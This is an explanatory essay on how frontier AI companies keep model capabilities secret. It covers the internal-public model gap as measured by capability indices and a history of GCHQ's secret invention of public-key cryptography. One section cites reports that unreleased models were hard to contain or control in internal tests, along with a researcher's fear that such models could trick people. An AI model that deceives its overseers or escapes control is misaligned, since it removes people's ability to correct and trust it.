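# Secrecy about frontier AI capabilities, public trust, and the case for disclosure

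## What an AI company can keep secret, and from whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models, and their staff normally work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can. Some models never go on sale. Most people, including lawmakers, therefore cannot directly examine the strongest current AI systems and depend on what the companies tell them, on leaks and on inference. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and that staff are debating whether to release future ones at all.

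The secrecy discussed here is about capabilities, which are things a developer can show a model doing, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in software.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data, much of it from the web. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, and an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes. The strengths are called weights. They make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers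 train the model further on narrower material and reward it for good answers, which can make it much better at mathematics or programming. Then they connect it to tools, filters and an interface.

Outsiders see parts of a model's development. Website owners can notice a company's program collecting their pages. Contract workers who rate a model's answers, or try to provoke bad ones, may see unfinished versions of it, and a firm that rents out chips knows that somebody is running a very large job. None of these people learns much about what the finished model will be able to do. The developer may not know either, and it can't keep a capability secret until its own people have noticed it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview to break into software,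 and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The same model, Mythos Preview, illustrates the rest of the route. In its system card (a company's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards), Anthropic described testing copies of the model from successive points in training. Early signs of unusual strength worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff then got an early version on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for dangers such as cyberattack and help with weapons. On 7 April, six weeks after staff began using it, Anthropic announced the model and gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work only.

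The staff's use of the model during those six weeks was internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Anthropic wrote in a separate risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, is based on the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Internal use continues after a model goes on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed even if it is also on sale, as long as the company uses it for sensitive jobs such as research on its next models or maintaining its own infrastructure.

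Information about an internal model can get out in ways the company does not plan. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information on how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Incidents can also reveal unreleased models, to which Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So can published results, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Each of these gives outsiders only limited information. The proof showed that the model was extraordinary at mathematics, but people could only guess at its other abilities.

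Once a model is on general release, anyone can test it, including journalists, academics and competitors, but they can test only the public product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A company can therefore get more out of its internal copy by letting it work on a problem for longer than a customer would pay for.

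### Five things that can be secret

Suppose a company trains a model called Sieve, which reads other people's code and finds flaws an attacker could use. Sieve is hypothetical, and its nearest real counterpart is Mythos Preview.

The company can hide the fact that Sieve finds such flaws at all. As long as this stays secret, software makers have no particular reason to hurry their repairs, and rivals have one less reason to try the same thing.

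If the company admits that much, it can still hide how strong Sieve is. "Finds flaws" might mean that it finds an occasional harmless crash, or that it can seize control of any popular web browser. Even one company's models can differ widely in this ability. Carlini and colleagues report an experiment in which models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

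A company can announce a very strong model and withhold nearly all the evidence: the flaws themselves, the records of Sieve's runs, the test scores and how the testers obtained them. Sometimes it has a good reason, since publishing an unrepaired flaw hands it to attackers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few. For some of the others they published a hash, a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, or feasibly write a different document that yields the same string. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the disclosure process for its flaw was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's owner. Anyone can then recalculate the string and confirm that the company had that document in April. Until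 then the hash proves little, because readers cannot tell whether the hidden flaw is serious or trivial. Outsiders could also judge the model by tests of cyber skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen and judged the model a major advance in writing attacks.

The method includes the data, the size and design of the network, and the training recipe the company used to make Sieve. People can use a model every day without learning any of this. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, the news article *Behold Mythos!* listed its size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, is more than 200 pages long and mostly covers tests and risks. It describes the training data only briefly, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-made material.

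Sieve's weights are the model itself, while everything else on the list is information about it. A thief who copied the weights could run Sieve without the company's filters and learn that the capability exists, how strong it is and what flaws it finds. The thief would still not know how to train another Sieve.

It is hard to reveal some of these secrets without revealing others. Anyone who sees good evidence of a capability can judge its strength, and anyone who knows its strength knows that it exists. If the company reported several hundred flaws to software makers in a month without saying how it had found them, some of the software makers would probably guess.

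### Who knows and who does not

Each of the five can be open to one audience and closed to another. On the day before the company announces Sieve, knowledge of it might stand like this:

| Audience | Existence | Strength | Evidence | Method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | No | No | No | No | No |
| Legislators | Rumour | No | No | No | No |
| Security agencies | Yes | Yes | Results of their own tests | No | No |
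| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Most of it, under a confidentiality agreement | In part | No |
| Chosen customers | Yes | From their own use | Flaws in their own programs | No | No |
| Rivals | Rumour | No | No | No | No |

Real arrangements are messier, partly because one organisation can belong to two audiences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for example, gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview, a model that the general public could not use. The launch partners included two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and Microsoft.

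Outside evaluators often see information that they may not publish. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, a periodic statement of the risks from all its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of the report that included five passages redacted from the published one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who cannot see the missing text therefore at least have an assessment from someone who has seen it.

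Different parts of government may also have access to different information. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which let people without access to the model read an official opinion that it was a step up from earlier ones. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also tests models before release. Other reports can stay inside government. Charnock and colleagues point out that laws in California and New York require companies to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Legislators who voted for these laws may know no more about what the summaries contain than the public does.

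Secrecy can also fail to stop the people it was aimed at while still keeping everyone else uninformed. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task), gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders kept the project secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The essay predicts that China's government will likewise find out about the most advanced AI, whether or not Americans do. One historical case is weak evidence for this forecast, but it does show that people may not learn a secret in the order its keepers planned.

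### Disclosure, release and open weights

Capability disclosure means telling someone outside the company what a model can do, with or without evidence. It does not include access to the model. Release means making the model available to the public or to paying customers, usually through a website or an API, while the company keeps the weights private. Publishing the weights, which makes a model "open-weight", lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines.

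A company can do any of these to a different degree. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had a model able to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers noted that the company did not plan to release it for months. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. A company can also release a model with different limits for different users. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for everybody and has filters that block risky work in biology and computer security, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser filters.

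Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, unlike other forms of disclosure. A company that releases a model without its weights can monitor how people use it, tighten the filters or withdraw it. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where nobody is monitoring. Even without the weights, other developers can train a cheaper model to imitate a released model's outputs, but they cannot do this from a statement of what the model can do.

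Public debate tends to use the single word "openness" for all of this. AI Futures Project admits that it once made the same mistake, treating openness as a scale from total secrecy to published weights and code. Its essay now favours a mixture in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists have no access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model release" for both downloadable weights and access through the company's computers. With terms this broad, someone who asks the company to be more open about Sieve may want a page of test results but be understood by an opponent as asking it to put Sieve on the internet.

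### The usual reasons on each side

The plainest reason for secrecy is competitive advantage. Competitors can learn about a company's strategy from news of a large training run or of how it divides its computing power, and a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company whose rivals lack it. Security is another reason, because a detailed account of safeguards can show attackers where the gaps are, and a description of an unrepaired flaw helps them exploit it. An admission of weak oversight can also draw regulators' attention and might later serve as evidence in court. A company may also hold back results because testing is unfinished. Anthropic found oversights late in its work on Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and an early figure would have carried the same error. Finally, executives may fear a public backlash and the disorder that could come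 with it.

The most practical argument for disclosure is that it gives defenders time to prepare. AI Frontiers calls the months between a capability's first appearance and its release an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders could repair software before attackers have models of similar strength. Disclosure also helps oversight, because policymakers cannot write sensible rules for how companies use models internally without knowing what those uses are. The argument from consent is that people who bear a technology's risks should have a say in whether a company takes them, which is impossible if they have never heard of them. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company earns more trust by disclosing its practices than by saying nothing, partly because disclosure leaves a record against which outsiders can check what the company later claims and does.

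## The gap between internal and public models

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best released model. People measure it in months or as a difference in capability. The two measures can diverge, since a company may keep its release delay at two months while the difference in capability doubles.

### How the gap opens

The gap opens when staff get a model that customers don't have. The model may be unfinished, and the checks before staff get it can be brief. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often not deployed safeguards on internal models.

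Releasing a model to the public takes much more work than using it internally. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists some of this work. The company has to build classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud firms, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Staff keep using the model in the meantime, and may have a better one by the time the product is ready.

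Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public altogether. Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety policy did not require this, so the decision was discretionary. The public waited until June for Fable 5, a version of a newer model, and then temporarily lost access to it. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, it returned in July after an export ban, so a government can widen the gap too.

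Part of the gap can remain after a model is released. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a standard set of test tasks, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

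Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose view appears in *ai 132 part 2 actively making it worse*, predicted that the internal and public versions of a model would differ mainly in their restrictions and in how much computing power they could spend on a question. He reasoned that a company has no reason to build entirely different models for itself and the public. The Fable and Mythos pairs fit his prediction, but Mythos Preview does not, because the public had no version of it for months.

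### Measuring capability with a single number

Measuring the capability gap requires a scale on which both models have a score. A single benchmark is a poor scale because strong models soon get nearly everything right and weak ones get nearly everything wrong. Different models also often have scores on different benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this much as one might compare pupils who sat different but overlapping sets of exams. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assume that

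score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and each benchmark's α sets how steeply its scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 88%, and a model one unit below it scores about 12%. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that came closest to reproducing 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

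The method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale with two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists them as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Five points are a quarter of the distance between those two models. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score closely tracks the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By their formula, five more points correspond to tasks roughly twice as long, although they fitted it to models from 2025 and earlier.

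Anthropic has its own version, which Cotra (2026) calls the AECI in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added its own tests. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and tests link the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's website. Comparing two Anthropic models on the AECI is more reasonable.

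### The size of the gap in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lets outsiders make that comparison because it graphs AECI scores for both public models and unnamed internal ones. In the post *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November 2026), Jacob Brinton used the graph to calculate the gap for each day from late February, when staff got the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a model labelled only "Model 4". The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 if one counts the period when Fable was unavailable.

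How many months a 5-point gap represents depends on the pace of progress. Before late 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 AECI points a year, so 5 points took about 3.9 months. METR estimates that the pace has since risen 1.9-fold, to about 29.5 points a year, at which 5 points take about 2 months. The faster pace applies to 2026, so on average the public was about two months behind Anthropic's staff, though those two months contained as much progress as nearly four months did before the pace rose.

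The speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which would put the delay between 1.4 and 2.6 months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.1 under some ways of analysing the benchmarks, which would make the delay about 3.5 months.

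Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had guessed in 2025, without data, that 3 to 9 months typically pass between a capability's first appearance and its announcement. Brinton's figure of two months is below that range, but it covers a different period. Kokotajlo's period may begin well before most staff can use the capability, and it ends at the announcement, while Brinton's continues until the public can use an equally good model. For Mythos Preview, staff had access six weeks before the announcement, and the public had to wait more than three months for Fable 5.

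Here is how much capability a fixed delay hides at each pace:

| Delay | AECI points hidden at the old pace (15.5 a year) | AECI points hidden at 1.9 times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 months | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 9 months | 11.6 | 22.1 |

A company could therefore keep the same release schedule and still leave the public further behind. At the new pace, a nine-month delay would hide more than the 20 points of progress that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

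Keeping models unreleased also made it harder for outsiders to notice that progress had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the internal scores rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is a small change compared with the estimate's uncertainty. Still, outsiders lacked some of the most recent data, which are the most useful for spotting a change of pace.

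The gap varied over the year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two of the internal models each share a date on METR's graph with a public model and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the public sometimes gets a model nearly as good as the company's best.

### What the index leaves out

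A five-point gap could come from small improvements in every field or a huge one in a single field, and the second would matter much more to anyone defending a computer network. Even among public models, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A single number can't show such differences, and an unreleased model's dangerous capabilities may be the ones that differ from its average.

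Index points are also an imperfect guide to useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The scores that determine the gap are among the least certain. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the index, explains that most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few tests are left to measure it, and that a different reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower its score. dprkay suggests that the apparent acceleration may be just noise, since the error bars on METR's graph are very large.

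Brinton's figure is probably too low, because METR dates an internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it and so doesn't count any earlier use by a small team. The scores also leave out the extra computing power that a company can give its internal copy. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests as a rough figure that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary users do.

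All of this concerns Anthropic. Brinton's calculation gives no estimate for OpenAI or Google.

### Unnamed sources and a famous proof

Much of the public evidence about OpenAI comes from Mills's news report on unreleased models at both companies. Her sources said rapid advances in reasoning had made these models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Employees at more than one company also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

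The report has more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to rest on one disgruntled employee. But Mills does not name the sources or give any model names, test scores or dates, so "far more powerful" could describe a gap of 5 points or 25. People alarmed about a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

Neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence that stronger models exist, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is and how badly the tests went, because outsiders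 can check neither.

The Riemann hypothesis proof from Anthropic's unreleased Claude is a different kind of evidence, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company or any anonymous source. It shows the least that the model and its user could do together and the latest date by which the model must have existed. Mills also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

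But a proof doesn't show how large the gap is unless we know whether the best public model could have found it with the same computing power and expert help. If it could, the hidden advantage was mostly in resources, as Brundage expected. Such results also reveal only what a company is willing to publish, and a company would probably keep secret an equally remarkable ability to break into banks.

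### Will the gap widen?

Patel argues that the gap will grow because the leading companies have more and more to lose by releasing models and more to gain by using them internally. His argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. For a company racing to achieve this first, preparing a product takes engineers away from speeding up the research. He also expects that if each new model visibly takes away another group of workers' jobs, companies will fear a reaction from the public or the government, which they could avoid by using their models in private. He notes that AI has not yet automated white-collar jobs from end to end.

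There is some evidence that internal use is growing. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12-fold from internal models.

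She finds that figure plausible for other reasons. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so to double overall progress a company must improve its methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The speed-up must then keep rising as the easy ideas run out, which brings her to about 10. The estimate is rough, but if it is anywhere near right, a few weeks' head start with a better model is very valuable to a company.

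The gap stays limited mainly because companies need customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies he tracked, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That revenue helps pay for the computing power that internal research depends on. Competition makes withholding progress even riskier. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, or roughly 5 or 6 points on Epoch's. If the field is still that close, a company that withheld further progress equal to the existing gap could fall from the top of the public rankings to around tenth.

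Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. By November it had also released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out. These releases count against the idea that the leading companies had already stopped selling strong models. They are weaker evidence about the gap, because a company can release a model every few weeks and still be two months behind its best internal model each time. Testing Patel's prediction would require repeating Brinton's calculation for later periods.

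A company might also earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which would offer outsiders access through products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. A company can also use an unreleased model to improve the ones it sells. dprkay suggests that the Opus models gained quickly in 2026 partly because Anthropic could train them on the output of Mythos. A company's strong financial incentive to keep selling good models is therefore weaker for its best one.

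Patel's prediction of a longer delay is plausible but unproven. It seems most likely to come true if one company pulls so far ahead that its second-best model still beats everyone else's. But if progress keeps accelerating, the capability gap between internal and public models will widen even if every company keeps releasing its models as promptly as it does now.

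## Public-key cryptography: a secret that outsiders rediscovered

A company that keeps a capability secret stays ahead only until outsiders reach the same result, which they can do through their own work, without a leak or theft. Public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind secure payments on the internet, is a well-documented example of this independent rediscovery. British government mathematicians began developing it in secret in 1969. American academics published the same methods in 1976 and 1977, and the British government did not admit its part until December 1997.

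### The key-distribution problem

Encrypting a message means scrambling it so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. Until the 1970s, the sender and the reader both needed the same key, a secret number or machine setting. Somebody had to carry the key from one to the other, and a dishonest courier could sell it to an enemy. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and American officials moving tons of keys around the world every day.

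The number of keys also grows much faster than the number of users. Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people who all want to talk privately with one another need 499,500 keys. Few people looked for a way around this. Ellis (1970) wrote in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that people generally thought it self-evident that the sender and recipient must share some secret beforehand.

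### Ellis's idea

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. His branch, CESG, protected the government's own communications. In *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, Singh (1999) writes that the work began in early 1969, when the military asked Ellis to look into the cost of distributing keys.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis traces his answer to a Bell Telephone report of October 1944. The report proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he knew exactly what he had added. He and the speaker shared no secret. Ellis concluded that two people could do without a shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night he wondered whether this could work for ordinary written messages,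 and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle.

His proof uses three enormous look-up tables. The recipient picks a random secret number, k, looks it up in the first table to get another number, x, and sends x to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table to find the message. Even an enemy who has all three tables and intercepts x and z cannot work back to k, if the numbers are large enough and the first two tables random enough. Singh compares x to an open padlock that the recipient hands out freely. Anyone can snap it shut on a box, but only the recipient has the key, which is k.

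Nobody could build such tables, but Ellis had shown that the idea was logically possible. He wrote it up in January 1970 and called it non-secret encryption. By his own account, he was weak in number theory, so he left the search for a practical version to others.

Clifford Cocks, who had just left a doctorate in number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973. About six weeks later his mentor described Ellis's problem to him. Cocks told Singh that he solved it in no more than half an hour. He explains in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he thought it had helped not to know how many people had already failed.

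### Cocks's scheme, worked through

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, sets out the method in about a page. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, n. (Neither prime may divide the other minus one.) Suppose p = 5 and q = 7, so n = 35. Someone who wants to send the message 2 raises it to the power n and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, which mathematicians write as "mod n":

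2³⁵ mod 35 = 18

The sender transmits 18. To decode it, the recipient needs two exponents. The first is a number that, multiplied by p, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by q − 1. Here that number is 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which is one more than a multiple of 6. The second, multiplied by q, must leave 1 on division by p − 1. That gives 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is one more than a multiple of 4. The recipient then calculates

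18⁵ mod 7 = 2

18³ mod 5 = 2

The number 2 is the only one from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and also when divided by 5. The two remainders can differ for other messages, such as 9, which leaves 2 and 4, but they still identify the message uniquely.

The method works because of Fermat's little theorem. If q is prime and does not divide a number, that number raised to the power q − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by q. So when the recipient divides by 7, each factor of 2⁶ can be replaced by 1. The sender raised 2 to the power 35 and the recipient raised the result to the power 5, which makes 2¹⁷⁵. Since 175 is 29 × 6 + 1, the remainder is 2. When the recipient divides by 5, each factor of 2⁴ can be replaced by 1. The total exponent is then 35 × 3 = 105, or 26 × 4 + 1, so the remainder is again 2.

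Finding the decoding exponents requires p and q, but an eavesdropper has only 35 and 18. Anyone can factorise 35, but factorising n quickly gets harder as n grows. Cocks estimated that it took roughly the fourth root of n steps, or about 10²⁵ for a 100-digit n. The work of encoding and decoding grows only as about the square or cube of the number of digits.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) published essentially the same method in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*. It is now called RSA, after their initials. The recipient chooses the encoding exponent, e, publishes it with n, and then finds a single decoding exponent, d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Cocks's scheme is the special case in which e equals n. In the example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 24 and d can be 11, since 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1, and 18¹¹ mod 35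 is again 2. Choosing a small e reduces the computation needed for encoding. Ellis regarded the two schemes as variants of one method.

The American paper also described using the method in reverse. The owner of d can sign a message by applying d to it, and anybody can check the signature with the public e. Neither Cocks's note nor Ellis's history mentions signatures, which became one of the main uses of the invention.

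### Who was first, and by how long

Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend of Cocks, also worked at GCHQ. He found the scheme so implausible that he spent five hours looking for a flaw, and he came up with a different solution. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes a method in which the message passes between the two sides three times while each side adds and then removes its own encryption.

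Later he found a simpler method, now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a base and a modulus, say 3 and 17. One side secretly picks 5 and sends 3⁵ mod 17, which is 5. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 3⁷ mod 17, which is 11. The first side raises the 11 it received to the power 5, and the second raises the 5 it received to the power 7. Both get 10 (mod 17), which they can use as a key. With large numbers, an eavesdropper who has seen both transmissions has no known quick way to work out the secret powers.

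This simpler method is often dated to 1974, but the earliest paper on it in GCHQ's files as published is Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. By then the journal that published Diffie and Hellman's paper had already received their manuscript, on 3 June. The dated papers give these leads:

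| Result | Paper inside GCHQ | Open paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working scheme based on factorising | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Simple key exchange | 10 August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The lead in the last row would be nearly three years if it were measured from Williamson's three-pass scheme of January 1974. Secrecy therefore kept the British ahead by just over three years on a full working method.

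The insiders did not anticipate the outsiders' progress. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis judged that Diffie and Hellman had the right concept but little idea how to make it work. Bomgardner says they found a method a month later, but that is hard to reconcile with the date on their manuscript unless they added the method in revision. They may already have had it when Ellis wrote. On 15 October an NSA official concluded in a memo that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

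The open researchers also moved faster from the idea of public-key cryptography to a practical method. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's paper to Cocks's, while the open researchers took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper of June 1976 to RSA. Two cases can't prove that openness made the difference, especially as Cocks solved the problem almost as soon as he heard of it. But he heard of it only because he had joined GCHQ, whereas anyone could read Diffie and Hellman's paper.

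### What the secrecy achieved

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied agencies but did not use it at the time. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency had seriously considered building a system and had decided, correctly in his view, that it would cost too much. The system was meant to save money on keys, but the computers of the day would have needed special hardware. Williamson estimated in 1976 that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He had also come to doubt the whole theory, because he could not prove that the method was secure. Ellis's history leaves out specific applications, so GCHQ may have found secret uses later.

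Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, blames the secrecy for this lack of progress. He argues that an academic with Williamson's doubts could have consulted the best mathematicians anywhere. This argument is only partly convincing. Campbell emphasizes that Williamson wished for somebody who knew more number theory, but Williamson wanted help choosing a suitable number, and he could have asked his colleague Cocks. Williamson's admission that he couldn't follow the new open research on how much computation different problems require is stronger evidence for Campbell's argument. Diffie and Hellman devoted a section of their paper to that research.

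Campbell also reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American*. By 1986 American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were running RSA, so even in national security the invention proved useful through the version that academics had published.

Academics and companies also built the industry. According to newspaper articles collected in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), MIT earned about $10 million from the RSA patent. Diffie had earned only about $10,000 in royalties, but he reckoned the invention had brought him more than a million dollars through good jobs. According to Singh, the company responsible for RSA products sold for $200 million in 1996. GCHQ had no patent because applying would have meant publishing the method, and in the early 1970s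 it was doubtful whether anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public and block it, but his managers overruled him.

After 1977 the mathematics was public, and GCHQ was hiding only that its staff had discovered it first. Singh writes that managers considered announcing this in 1984 but backed out when *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government. The agency's own explanation, which Gutmann (1997), in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, passed on to a mailing list, was that there had been no urgency. GCHQ finally disclosed it because Cocks was due to present new work on RSA at an open conference, where somebody might ask whether he had invented it. Ellis died on 25 November 1997. GCHQ published his history of the discovery on 16 December, the date given in Schneier (1998), in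 *Crypto-Gram*, and Cocks spoke two days later.

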